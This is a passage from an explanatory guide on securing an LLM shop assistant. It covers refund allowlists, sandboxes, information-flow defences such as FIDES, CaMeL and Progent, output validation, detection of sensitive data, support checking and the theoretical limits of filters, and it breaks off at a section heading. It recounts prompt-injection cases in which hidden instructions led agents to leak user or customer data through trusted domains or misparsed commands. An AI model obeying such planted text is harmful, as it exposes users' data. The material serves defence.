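For a $40 kettle, the limit is $40 before any refund and zero after a full refund. A customer with several orders could still collect several refunds, so the shop may also want to cap the daily total. The code has to treat the check and the payment as a single step. Otherwise, two requests that arrive together could both pass before either refund is recorded.

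The customer's identity, the price and the original card all come from the shop's records. The model supplies only the order number and the amount. The shop could drop the fourth rule by building a refund tool with no card field that always refunds the original card. Weng and colleagues rank removing a capability like this above any rule that code has to check.

Even if a lie or a hidden instruction leads to an undeserved refund that passes all four rules, the shop loses at most $40 on that order, and the money goes to the customer's own card, where an outside attacker can't collect it. An allowlist can therefore limit the damage from an attack that no check detected.

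### Rules that match text instead of meaning

People can write the same shell command in many ways, but Claude Code's command rules compare text. Anthropic calls patterns that try to restrict a command's arguments "fragile". In its example, a rule meant to allow downloads only from GitHub fails to match if the command uses "https" instead of "http" or puts an option before the address.

If a deny rule misses a variant of a command, the forbidden program may run, whereas a gap in an allow rule only gives the user an unnecessary prompt. Anthropic warns that a deny rule covers the form of a command that Claude usually writes and "isn't a security boundary around the program".

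A 2025 flaw in Claude Code shows how hard it is to judge commands by their text. Claude Code lets certain read-only commands run without approval. GitLab's *CVE-2025-66032* (2025), an entry in a public catalogue of software flaws, records that Claude Code misread some shell syntax, so a command could pass the read-only check and then run arbitrary code. To exploit this, an attacker first had to get hostile text into the agent's context. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 1.0.93. According to the current documentation, when Claude Code can't fully parse a command, it asks the user for approval.

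An allowlist also can't block commands that are never checked against it. MITRE's *CVE-2026-22708* (2026) describes this problem in Cursor, another programming tool. Some commands built into the shell ran without approval even though they weren't on the user's allowlist. They could change settings that affected the trusted commands, so a permitted program might not behave as the user expected. Version 2.3 fixed this.

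### Programs that can do anything

An allowlist that includes Python permits almost everything, because Python runs whatever code it receives. Many users write such rules. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands. It also reports that 5% allowed any command outright and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python, which Anthropic considers "essentially equivalent in practice" to allowing any command.

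NIST's *CVE-2025-55284 Detail* attributes a similar, earlier flaw in Claude Code to an "overly broad allowlist of safe commands". Hostile text in the agent's context could lead it to read a file and send the contents over the network without asking the user. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 1.0.4.

Whoever adds a program to an allowlist has to consider all its options, including the ones nobody plans to use. The "find" command, for example, searches for files but can also delete them. Claude Code now asks the user about such uses even if a general rule permits "find".

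A sandbox instead restricts which files and domains any program can reach. A Python script can then run freely but can't send data to an unlisted domain. The operator has to make sure the sandbox is running. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code by default shows a warning and continues without it, although a setting changes this to a hard failure.

### Domains that accept data from anyone

People often allowlist a domain because they trust the company that owns it, though other people may have accounts there too. Docker, which makes software for running programs in isolation, warns that permitting a broad domain such as github.com also permits access to everything users have put there, and that an agent could use the site to leak data.

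Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent that works with a user's files inside a virtual machine, had network rules that permitted Anthropic's own domain, which the agent needed. According to InfoQ (2026), an outside researcher disclosed that a malicious file could make Claude upload the user's files through that domain to an attacker's account. The upload passed the destination check because the domain was permitted.

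Anthropic added a proxy inside the virtual machine that accepts only the session token issued to that machine. The agent can still reach the domain, but it can't use someone else's account there. InfoQ concludes that allowlisting a domain grants access to every function reachable through it.

The proxy in Claude Code's sandbox couldn't tell one account from another, since it reads only the name of the requested site and doesn't decrypt the traffic. A check needs to inspect the request itself to do that. The shop could avoid the problem by giving its assistant a parcel-tracking tool that takes an order number, instead of general access to the courier's site.

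### Lists that go stale

A correct allowlist entry can become dangerous without anyone editing the list. In 2025, researchers at Noma Security found an example in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building agents that work with a company's customer records. SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* explains that hidden instructions in an enquiry form could make an agent send customer data to an outside server. Salesforce had also let one of its trusted domains expire, so anyone could have registered it and received the data at an address that Salesforce's rules still accepted.

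Salesforce regained control of the domain. It also began enforcing a list of trusted URLs for Agentforce, so that its agents can't call or generate links to other addresses, as The Hacker News (2025) reports. This is a stronger fix than renewing one domain, but it still relies on Salesforce and its customers to keep control of every address on the list. A shop with five approved domains could put their renewal dates in a calendar and remove a supplier's domain on the day the contract ends.

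### Permission that depends on where data came from

The rules so far ignore why the model proposed an action. Some designs therefore track the origin of the data behind each action.

Glean's workplace assistant offers a simple allowlist for links. It keeps a link in an answer if the link came from a trusted tool, belongs to a trusted domain or appeared in the user's message. It can strip any other link, including one that the model invented.

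Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply the idea to all of an agent's actions. Their system, FIDES, attaches two labels to every piece of data. An integrity label marks it as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label lists who may read it. When the system combines data, it keeps the stricter label:

- trusted + untrusted = untrusted
- readers of A and B together = (readers of A) ∩ (readers of B)

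Suppose staff and customer 771 may read an order note, but only staff may read a fraud note. Only staff may then read a text based on both, so code can stop the assistant from emailing that text to the customer, whatever its wording.

With integrity labels, reading one untrusted email makes the model's whole context untrusted, so a strict policy would block every refund from then on. FIDES avoids this by hiding untrusted text from the model that chooses the actions. Suppose the customer writes, "If the courier's email confirms the damage, refund order 5518."

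1. The assistant fetches the email. The system labels the text untrusted and stores it in a variable, and the model receives only the variable's name.
2. The model sends the variable to a second model, which has no tools, and asks whether the email confirms the damage. The system restricts the answer to yes or no.
3. The first model reads the answer. If it is yes, the model proposes the refund, using the order number from the customer's message.
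4. Code checks the labels. The answer is still untrusted, but a single yes or no has no room for an instruction, so the policy can permit the refund.

A hidden instruction could still trick the second model into answering yes. It could not change the order number or start a different action.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The completion figures below are averages over the benchmark's four settings, without attacks.

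| Agent | Successful injections | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 152 | 84% |
| Labels and policy checks, untrusted text not hidden | 0 | 42% |
| FIDES without policy checks | 21 | 61% |
| FIDES with policy checks | 0 | 50% |

The researchers emphasise that FIDES completes 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic agent with the same checks. But a company that has no defence yet would compare FIDES's 50% with the 84% completed without any defence, which is a large loss. Some of that loss occurs because the model has difficulty working with variables. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES's lead over the basic agent grew to 16 points. Current models would probably lose less than GPT-4o did, but this experiment can't show how much less.

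The zeros for FIDES with checks exclude three attacks that AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted as successes, which the researchers reclassified after reading them. The researchers also labelled a field untrusted whenever at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it, so no attack could arrive in a field that they had wrongly trusted. A shop can't label its fields this way because it doesn't know in advance which ones attackers will use. If it labels product names as trusted and a marketplace seller can edit them, the checks will let through an instruction hidden there. The tests also didn't use restricted answers, like the yes or no above, because most of the benchmark's tasks didn't need them.

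CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, splits the work between two models. One writes a plan from the user's request alone, before the agent reads any untrusted data. The other, which has no tools, processes that data. An interpreter carries out the plan, tracks the origin of each value and checks a policy before every tool call. If an instruction hidden in the data replaces a recipient's address, the interpreter can block the message because the new address came from a source the policy doesn't allow.

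Sources disagree on whether CaMeL makes agents less useful. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all of AgentDojo's injections with comparable task performance. Shi and colleagues write that it reduces the agent's usefulness and requires changes to its internal design.

### Rules written for each task

Shi and colleagues' system, Progent, uses a language model to read the user's request and write an allowlist for that task alone, without adding labels to data. If a customer asks about order 5518, for example, the list might permit searches and refunds for that order only. Code then blocks any tool call that matches no rule on the list.

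The list may have to change as the agent learns more, and a hidden instruction could influence the model that rewrites it. Progent therefore compares each new list with the old one. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical conditions can all hold at once, looks for a call that the new list allows and the old list does not:

- The old rule permits refunds of up to $50 on order 5518, and the new one permits up to $40. The solver finds no newly permitted call, so the change takes effect automatically.
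- The new rule permits up to $400. A $51 refund is newly permitted, so the change needs approval.

On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, a second benchmark of attacks on agents, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agent completed about as many tasks as before on both. Progent appears to reduce task completion much less than FIDES does, but the two teams ran different sets of attacks and counted them differently.

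In these main tests, the researchers set Progent to approve every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The solver's guarantee that permissions can't grow without approval therefore offered no protection, and the 1.0% mostly reflects how well the language model wrote the lists. When a person reviewed the initial list and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of changes were expansions, so there was little to review.

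FIDES, CaMeL and Progent all start from the user's request and treat it as trustworthy. This suits an employee whose assistant reads strangers' emails, but a shop can't trust every customer who asks for money. Tracking the origin of data protects an honest customer from a hostile email, but the shop still needs fixed limits to protect itself from dishonest customers. Progent also supports such limits, as general rules that a task's own allowlist can't weaken.

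### The cost of strict lists

Someone has to keep an allowlist up to date. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but "high-maintenance", because each new capability needs configuring. Agentforce Coworker, a Salesforce assistant, removes URLs from its answers by default. An administrator has to add each outside source, such as Google Docs, according to Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)*. If a shop whose assistant follows a similar rule changes couriers, customers will get no tracking links from the assistant until someone adds the new courier's site to the list.

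Strict lists also block legitimate work, and people respond by loosening them. A programmer who has approved twenty harmless Python commands will be tempted to approve all Python commands. Anthropic found that the share of users with their own allow rules was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. A list that is too strict can therefore become less safe than a slightly looser one that people don't change.

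The alternative is to ask a person whenever no rule applies. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the company replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

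Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier reviews actions instead of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%. People rejected only 6 of the 116 it missed, so having a person review everything after the classifier would have raised the total to 89.6%.

Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default, and the testers might have been more careful if they had been working on their own code. Even so, the gap is too large for that to explain easily. Auto mode still applies fixed permission rules before the classifier runs, but it sets aside broad allow rules such as those for Python. The agent usually looks for a safer route after a block, and the program returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

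In August 2025, Salesforce began to require human confirmation before Agentforce's standard actions cancel an order or reset a password, according to its *Security Advisories*. This is easier to justify than a prompt for every command, because such actions are rarer and their consequences are clear. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They evidently read the plans, though they may often reject one because it is poor rather than dangerous.

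The shop can follow the same principle. Code can approve a $40 refund that meets all four rules and refuse any refund to a new card. Staff would then review only refunds above $50, alongside the order history and the customer's message.

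## Output validation: form, sensitive data and factual support

An output validator checks that a model's answer has the required form or content before a person or program uses it. For example, code can compare a refund with a limit only if it can find the amount in the output. A customer would understand "Happy to give you the forty dollars back!", but a payment service couldn't use it. Some checks are exact and others involve judgement. Code can always tell whether a record has the required fields. It can usually find a card number, but it finds names less reliably and can't determine by itself whether a reply follows from the returns policy. To detect threats or abuse in a reply, the shop needs a policy classifier, as it does for incoming messages.

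### The form of a refund record

Programs often exchange data as JSON, a text format made up of named fields and values. A JSON Schema specifies which fields a record must contain and the type of each value. The shop's schema might require two whole numbers, an order number and an amount in dollars. Suppose customer 771 has asked for a full refund on the $40 kettle in order 5518. The model's output could fail at any of three stages:

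| Model's output | Valid JSON | Fits the schema | Passes the business rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| I've approved the $40 | No | | |
| `{"order": 5518, "amount": "forty"}` | Yes | No | |
| `{"order": 5581, "amount": 40}` | Yes | Yes | No, the order belongs to another customer |
| `{"order": 5518, "amount": 4}` | Yes | Yes | No, the customer paid $40 |
| `{"order": 5518, "amount": 40}` | Yes | Yes | Yes |

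The business rules compare the record with the order database. The refund tool's limits would stop the refund on order 5581 but not the $4 refund, which is below every limit. For a full refund, the business rules require the amount to equal what remains of the price paid.

The shop could also replace the amount with a field set to "full" or "partial", and have code look up the price for full refunds so the model can't get that amount wrong. But if the customer bought two identical kettles in separate orders, a refund on the undamaged one would still pass every rule, because the database doesn't record which kettle cracked.

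### Constrained decoding, step by step

A developer can ask for a format in the prompt and check the result afterwards, or use constrained decoding, which prevents the model from producing any other format. The strength of the guarantee varies. According to OpenAI's *Structured outputs*, the company's older JSON mode ensures only valid JSON, so it would allow "forty" where the schema requires a number. Its Structured Outputs feature also enforces the schema.

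A language model normally gives every possible next token a probability and then picks one. As Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, describe it, the decoder first sets the probability of every token that would break the format to zero. It then scales up the others so that they add up to 1:

new probability = old probability / Z

Here Z is the total probability that the model originally gave to the permitted tokens. Suppose the model has to write a record with one field, `{"amount": 40}`:

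1. The record must begin with an opening brace and the field name. The format permits nothing else, so the model has no choice to make.
2. A whole number must follow. The model gives "40" a probability of 50%, "$" 30%, "forty" 10% and "400" 10%. The decoder removes "$" and "forty", which leaves Z = 0.6. The probability of "40" rises to 83% and that of "400" to 17%.
3. Suppose the decoder picks "40". The model gives the closing brace 80% and the word "dollars" 20%. The decoder removes "dollars", so the brace is certain.
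4. The record is complete, and the only permitted token is the one that ends the output.

Without the constraint, the model would have had a 40% chance (0.5 × 0.8) of writing a valid record for $40. The constraint raises that chance to 83%, but it also raises the chance of a wrong amount from 10% to 17%. If "$", "forty" and "40 dollars" would all have led to the right amount, 90% of the unconstrained answers would have meant $40. Constrained decoding makes more answers usable here, but it also replaces some correct answers that were badly formatted with valid records for the wrong amount.

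A maximum of $50 in the schema would also have removed "400", but support for such limits varies. Google Cloud's *Structured outputs with Anthropic Claude models* notes that structured outputs with Claude don't support limits on numbers or text length, so the shop's own code would have to check the amount. On Amazon Bedrock, a schema can name a default value, such as dollars for the currency, but AWS warns that the decoder doesn't insert it, so an optional currency field stays missing if the model leaves it out.

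Anthropic's *Structured outputs* promises responses that always fit the schema, with no need to retry because of schema violations. The guarantee has two exceptions, which OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* also describes. The model may return a refusal instead of the requested record, or the output may reach its length limit and stop partway through. Anthropic reports a refusal with an ordinary success code, so a program that checks only that code could try to process the refusal as if it were the record. The program should check why the model stopped before it reads the output.

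### Whether format constraints make answers worse

Nguyen and colleagues prove that masking can't lower the probability of the right answer if that answer fits the format and the prompt and the reasoning before the answer stay the same. Masking divides that probability by the Z of each step, and no Z is greater than 1. The result bears on developers' long-held suspicion that models reason less well when they have to produce JSON. Nguyen and colleagues count an answer as wrong if software can't extract it, which is fair for a payment service but not for a human reader. They would therefore count "$40" in the example above as an error.

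Their experiments with open models of up to 32 billion parameters mostly agree with the proof. In one task, models had to join the last letters of four names. Restricting the final answer to exactly four letters raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B from 86.8% to 89.9%. Limits on the value, such as this one, helped more consistently than limits on the format alone. This task suits limits on the value unusually well because the length of the answer is known in advance.

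Other researchers attribute most of the accuracy loss to the request for a format. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested models on mathematics, science questions and logic puzzles, with answers in JSON and three other formats. Across six open-weight models, asking for a format in the prompt lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6 points. The models recovered most of the loss when they answered freely and then reformatted the answer in a second call. Three newer commercial models lost little or no accuracy when the prompt asked for a format, although one of them, GPT-5.4 nano, did much worse when the decoder enforced formats other than JSON.

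*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found nearly the opposite. Asking three models for JSON changed their accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points, while enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B, 4.4 on gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 on Llama-3.1-8B. The effect evidently depends heavily on the model. One likely reason is that the distortion depends on how much probability the model already gave to permitted tokens, a result that *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026) attributes to earlier research. If a model nearly always writes valid JSON, that probability, Z, is close to 1 and masking changes almost nothing.

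The most worrying figures come from very small models. Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, tested three models with under two billion parameters on short reasoning tasks. Enforcing a schema raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100% but lowered the share of correct answers from 19.7% to 11.0%. One of the three models became more accurate, though.

Ray also had one of these models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, turn meeting requests into calendar records. 91.5% of the records were right when the format was only in the prompt, compared with 48% when the decoder enforced it. In one case, the request was for a 30-minute meeting but the record gave 180 minutes, which a calendar would have accepted.

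Masking alone can't easily explain this drop. The records written without enforcement were already all valid, so a decoder that permitted every valid record should have left them unchanged. The prompts may have differed, or the decoder may have required details, such as spacing, that the validity check didn't test. Of the 104 wrong records, 102 were wrong only in the duration, which also looks more like a fault in how the decoder handled that field than a general loss of reasoning.

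The shop's safest arrangement is to let the assistant work out the refund in ordinary text and write the record at the end, which Ray calls "reason free, constrain late". The shop could then run 200 past refund requests with and without enforcement and count the records that are valid but wrong, because a dashboard that tracks only parsing errors would show an improvement even if the refunds got worse.

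### Finding sensitive data

The reply to the customer is prose, so a schema can check little of it. The shop's main concern is that the reply might contain a card number, a password or another customer's address.

Card numbers are the easiest to find because they have a known length and contain a checksum. A pattern first finds any run of 16 digits. Code then doubles every second digit, starting from the second-last and moving left, and subtracts 9 from any result above 9. If the resulting 16 digits add up to a multiple of 10, the number could be a card. The standard test number 4111 1111 1111 1111 passes because its total is 30. Only about one in ten random 16-digit numbers passes, so the checksum removes most false alarms from parcel numbers. Many access keys for online services also start with the same characters and have a fixed length, so a pattern can match them.

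Names have no such structure, and "Rose" could be a customer or the colour of a kettle, so developers use learned recognisers, which are models trained on text in which people have marked the names. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compares three designs. The open-source library spaCy uses a trained recogniser. Microsoft's Presidio combines patterns for structured items with spaCy for names. The third design prompts a general language model to list the personal data it finds. *SurrogateShield* (2026) explains that Presidio can replace the items it finds with placeholders, hash them or mask them. The paper also points out that cloud detection services require the shop to send them the text it wants to protect.

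Published accuracy figures vary widely with the types of data a detector is asked to find. *PIIBench* (Jha, 2026) combined ten datasets covering 48 types of personal data and ran eight existing detectors on them. Presidio did best, with an F1 score of 0.1385 out of 1, and it found nothing for most types. These scores probably reflect gaps in coverage more than poor recognition. Several of the detectors were built for general categories such as people, organisations and places, and a detector with no category for passport numbers won't report them.

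The opposite mistake is to trust a high average score. *REDACT* (2026), a benchmark covering 51 types of sensitive data in 25 languages, was created partly because of evidence that good overall scores often hide severe failures on particular types. *REDACT* also notes that earlier public benchmarks didn't record whether a text actually disclosed something. For example, a detector should block a full card number but allow "Your card ending in 1111", which mentions a card without disclosing its full number. The shop can avoid both problems by testing a detector separately on each type of data it holds.

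Disguised data affects these methods differently. If the model writes a card number in words, the pattern for 16 digits doesn't match and the checksum never runs. Base64 encoding, which rewrites text in a different set of characters, hides both names and numbers. Code can undo the encodings its developer anticipated and then run the usual checks, but someone can always choose another encoding. A card number is hard to paraphrase because every digit matters, but it's much easier to describe a person without naming them, as in "the retired headteacher at the end of Mill Lane". A name recogniser would miss that description. A language model might flag it, but would have to judge whether it fits only one person.

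The shop can also check replies against its own customer records, which a general detector doesn't have. Code can compare each address in a reply with the one on the logged-in customer's account and remove any that differ. A general detector can recognise "12 Mill Lane" as an address, but can't identify whose it is. Keeping other customers' records out of the model's prompt is better still, because the model then can't repeat their addresses in a form the check misses.

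### Whether a reply follows from its sources

A reply can have the right form, contain no private data and still be wrong about a shop's returns policy. Suppose the policy reads: "Customers may return unopened kettles within 30 days. They pay the postage." The assistant writes: "You can return an unopened kettle within 30 days, and we'll cover the postage. Refunds take five days." The policy supports the 30-day limit, contradicts the free postage and contains nothing about refund times.

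One way to detect this is with an entailment model, a classifier trained to predict whether one text follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) splits an answer into single claims and tests each one against source passages of several sizes. If the model predicts with high confidence that the source contradicts even one claim, the system flags the whole answer. Under this rule, the promise of free postage would be enough to flag the shop's reply.

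A general language model can do the same job from written instructions. *The LLM Pro Finance Suite* (2025) includes a prompt for dividing an answer into short claims, labeling each as supported, contradicted, unsupported or ambiguous, and quoting the evidence. The share of supported claims then determines a score from 1 to 5. An answer with nine supported claims and one contradicted claim gets a 4. That may be reasonable for comparing models, but a live check that passed every 4 would let through a false promise of free postage if the rest of a long reply was accurate.

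These judges make a lot of mistakes on individual claims. *HalluGuard* (2025) reports that Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose model, averaged 77.6% balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of datasets in which people marked whether a document supports each claim. Its scores on the separate datasets ranged from 60.2% to 90.0%. Balanced accuracy is the average of a judge's accuracy on supported claims and its accuracy on unsupported claims, so a judge that approved everything would score 50%. Newer and larger models would probably do better, at a higher cost per reply.

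Errors on single claims add up quickly. If a judge correctly passes 78% of supported claims and its errors are independent, a reply with five supported claims would pass on all five only 29% of the time. This is a good reason to block a reply only when the judge is confident that a claim contradicts the sources, and to treat a claim that is merely missing from them more leniently, perhaps by removing the sentence. Some invented details, such as the five days for a refund, will then get through.

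The checking procedure can matter as much as the model. Deepchecks, a company that sells evaluation tools, compared its own support checker with two judges that both used OpenAI's GPT-4o (*Deepchecks*, 2026). It measured how well each method ranked supported answers above unsupported ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On answers to reading-comprehension questions that GPT-4 had corrupted, one GPT-4o judge scored 0.83, the other scored 0.65, and Deepchecks' checker scored 0.92. A vendor's test of its own product deserves some suspicion, but the gap between the two GPT-4o judges doesn't depend on that product.

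Code can do part of the checking for numbers and dates. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) describes a check that looks for each extracted value in the source, allowing for small differences, and tests whether related fields add up. This would catch a reply that gives 60 days when the policy contains only 30, but it would miss one that says refunds take 30 days, because the policy uses "30 days" to mean something else.

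### Checking answers with formal logic

The most rigorous approach turns the policy into logic. Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks, part of Bedrock Guardrails, are a commercial example. For the shop, such a check would involve three steps:

1. A language model translates the policy into rules, which a person reviews. One rule might be: return allowed → (days since delivery ≤ 30 and kettle unopened).
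2. When the assistant drafts a reply, a model translates that too. "You can still return the kettle you opened last week" becomes: return allowed, days = 7, kettle opened.
3. A solver, the kind of program that Progent uses to compare allowlists, finds that these statements contradict the rule, so the check fails the reply.

In the third step, the solver always returns the same verdict for the same statements, and it can identify the rule that the reply broke. The first two steps, however, depend on a language model's reading of ordinary prose. If a customer has opened the parcel but not the box inside, the translation might record the kettle as opened. The solver would then apply the rules correctly to a statement that doesn't match the original text, and reject it.

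*Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning* (2026) therefore distinguishes such translation failures from unsupported outputs labeled "verified". Translation failures can be hard to notice. *LEANGUARD* (2026) cites work on wrong translations that still produce the same solver verdict. If the shop tested its rules only by checking verdicts on sample replies, it could approve a faulty rule that happened to give the right result each time. Someone who knows the returns policy should also read the rules, which is feasible for a page of policy but much harder for a whole manual.

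None of these methods would catch a reply that faithfully repeats an outdated policy page.

### Treating output as untrusted

A reply may pass every validator and still harm the program that receives it. For example, the reason field in the refund record might accept any text, including text that a browser or database would interpret as a command. Customers and their emails influence what the model writes, so *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* advises developers to treat the model like any other user. This guidance comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes widely used lists of software risks.

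The right precaution depends on where the text is going. If staff read the assistant's notes in a browser, the page should escape them first. Escaping replaces characters that have a special meaning in HTML, such as "<", with codes that the browser displays as ordinary text. A script hidden in the notes then appears as text and doesn't run.

Databases need a different method, the parameterised query, which sends the command and the data separately. Suppose the assistant looks up a customer called O'Brien, and the program builds its query by joining pieces of text. An apostrophe marks the end of a text value in the query language SQL, so the database treats "Brien" as part of the command. Here this causes only an error, but an attacker could supply a name that ends with a real command. With a parameterised query, the database fixes the command first and treats the name purely as data.

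Some programs act on output before anyone clicks on it. The customer's browser, for example, normally fetches any image in a reply from the address given, and that address can include private data from the conversation. The shop can block this by displaying images only from its own site. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that OWASP's newest edition explicitly covers such automatic fetching and hidden control codes that can affect a programmer's terminal.

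OWASP (2026) published the Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026 in August. Improper output handling fell from fifth in 2025 to tenth. Misinformation, the risk that support checks address, rose from ninth to seventh. The 2026 ranks come from the list in SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, an article produced with OWASP. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* confirms that the list is in rank order.

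The ranking mostly reflects opinion, since a vote among practitioners made up three quarters of the weight and 7,714 recorded incidents made up the rest, according to Invicti. Practitioners ranked misinformation near the bottom, but it was near the top in the incident data. Invicti says improper output handling fell in the ranking because other risks became more urgent, not because it became less dangerous. Escaping and parameterised queries are much older than language models, so a shop that already escapes its customers' reviews can use the same code for the assistant's replies.

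## What no text filter can decide

Better training data and thresholds can reduce a check's errors, but for some rules, no check that only reads text can get every case right. Researchers have proved several such limits, and how much each one matters to the shop depends on the assumptions in its proof.

### When a perfect filter exists

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) treats a policy as a set of forbidden outputs. A perfect filter blocks every output in the set and passes all others. A filter can easily meet the first requirement alone by blocking everything, or the second alone by passing everything.

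A policy is decidable if there is an algorithm that can take any text and correctly answer, in a finite but possibly very long time, whether the policy forbids it. Amer and colleagues prove that if a model can produce every possible finite text, a perfect filter for its outputs exists exactly when the policy is decidable.

One direction of the proof is immediate. If the algorithm exists, the filter can run it on each output and block whatever the policy forbids.

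For the other direction, suppose we have a perfect filter and want to know whether a particular text is forbidden. The filter may need the prompt as well as the output, so we first search for a prompt that can lead to this text, trying every combination of prompt and random choices in order. The search must end, because the model can produce any text. We then give the filter the prompt and the text, and its verdict tells us whether the text is forbidden. The search and the filter together are an algorithm that decides the policy, so the policy is decidable.

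If a policy is undecidable, every filter makes infinitely many errors. If a filter made only twelve, a developer could make it perfect by adding twelve exceptions, but no perfect filter exists for an undecidable policy. For the same reason, a filter that never misses a forbidden text must block infinitely many permitted ones. A language model used as the filter has the same limit because it is also an algorithm.

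### Banned phrases and running programs

A list of banned phrases is a decidable policy, because code can read any reply once and always determine correctly whether it contains a banned phrase. But the list may not cover everything the shop wants to prevent. If it bans only "free replacement", the filter will correctly pass "we'll send you a new kettle at no charge", even though that reply makes the same offer.

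A policy about what a program does when it runs is usually undecidable. Suppose the shop also uses a model to write scripts, and forbids any script that would ever delete the order database. Consider a script with two steps:

1. Run a calculation, P, that doesn't touch the database.
2. Delete the database.

A script might run a calculation and delete a database only if the calculation finishes. A filter that could always predict whether such a script deletes the database could also determine, for any calculation, whether it ever finishes. This is the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm solves it. Running the script in a test environment doesn't solve it either, because a calculation still running after a day might finish the next.

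The same argument covers every policy based purely on how programs behave, as long as it forbids some behaviour and permits some. This is a version of Rice's theorem, from 1953. Restricting the question can make it decidable. For example, a check can find out whether a script deletes the database within its first million steps by running it for that many steps on a copy of the database.

Most of the shop's rules are not about programs. Amer and colleagues do extend the result to messages that lead a recipient to do something harmful, but only for an imaginary recipient who carries out any encoded program exactly, with unlimited time and memory. They add that it "is not a theorem about persuasion". The shop's rule against threats doesn't even define a definite set of texts, because people disagree about whether "you'll be sorry" is a threat. Until someone settles such cases, the theorem doesn't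 apply to the rule.

### Judging the text or watching the action

Amer and colleagues distinguish a guard, which judges a text before anyone uses it, from a monitor, which observes each action of a running program and can stop it. A monitor can handle the script above by letting P run and stopping the script if it then tries to delete the database. If P never finishes, the script never reaches the deletion, so the monitor doesn't need to act. The monitor doesn't have to predict whether P will finish, so it can enforce the rule exactly, which no guard can do.

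A perfect monitor exists exactly when an algorithm can decide whether a sequence of actions breaks the rule. "No refund above $50" meets this condition, and so does "no more than $100 in refunds per customer per day", since code can add up the refunds so far. The shop's tool-call check is a monitor in this sense. This is a strong reason to protect money with limits and allowlists at the refund tool instead of with a classifier that reads the conversation.

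The guarantee holds only if the monitor observes every action and can stop each one before it takes effect. A background job that issues refunds without going through the monitor would break the guarantee.

A monitor also has no advantage over a text filter when the harm lies in the text being delivered. It can detect that the assistant is about to email a script to a supplier, but determining whether the script would ever delete the supplier's files is the original undecidable problem. A monitor on the supplier's computer could still stop the deletion.

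### What the theorem leaves open

Real models have a length limit, so the set of forbidden outputs is finite, and a perfect filter exists in principle as a list of them. That list could be too long to store, since a model with 50,000 tokens to choose from can write about 10⁴⁷ different ten-token replies. Amer and colleagues also prove that, for an undecidable policy, no single algorithm can produce the right filter for every length limit. They point out, however, that this doesn't show that the filter for any particular limit is unavailable or takes a lot of computation.

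The theorem also sets no minimum average error, because a filter's infinitely many errors might all be on texts that no customer will ever receive. Suppose some finite collection of replies covers 99.9% of what the assistant will write. A filter that passes only the permitted replies in that collection never misses a forbidden reply, and it wrongly blocks a permitted one at most 0.1% of the time. Such a filter exists for any policy and any tolerance, but building it requires labeling the collection correctly, and no general algorithm can do that for an undecidable policy.

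A low average error gives little protection against people who search for the remaining errors. Amer and colleagues express this as a lower bound:

expected loss per use ≥ α · σ · λ

Here α is the share of uses that come from an attacker, σ is the attacker's chance of getting a forbidden output past the filter, and λ is the smallest loss from such an output. If one use in 1,000 comes from an attacker who succeeds half the time, and each success costs the shop at least $400, the expected loss is at least $0.20 per use, or $2,000 over 10,000 uses. The filter's accuracy on ordinary messages doesn't change this figure. The bound also applies to decidable policies if the filter is imperfect.

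### A proof about "any finite set of guardrails"

A different proof received more publicity. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026) reported that Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, had proved that for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt defeats it. NIST made the same claim in its announcement and compared guardrails to the axioms in Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no finite set of axioms can prove every truth of mathematics.

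*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) shows that some true statements about forbidden prompts have no proof that a given checker can verify. This doesn't establish that every guardrail misses some forbidden prompt. The statements concern the length of the shortest program that outputs a prompt, and a guardrail can block a prompt even if it can't determine that length. A guardrail that blocks every prompt would be useless, but it is also a counterexample to the claim. The paper's practical advice, to keep searching for new attacks and update the rules to cover them, is sensible with or without the theorem.

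### Answers in a code the filter doesn't know

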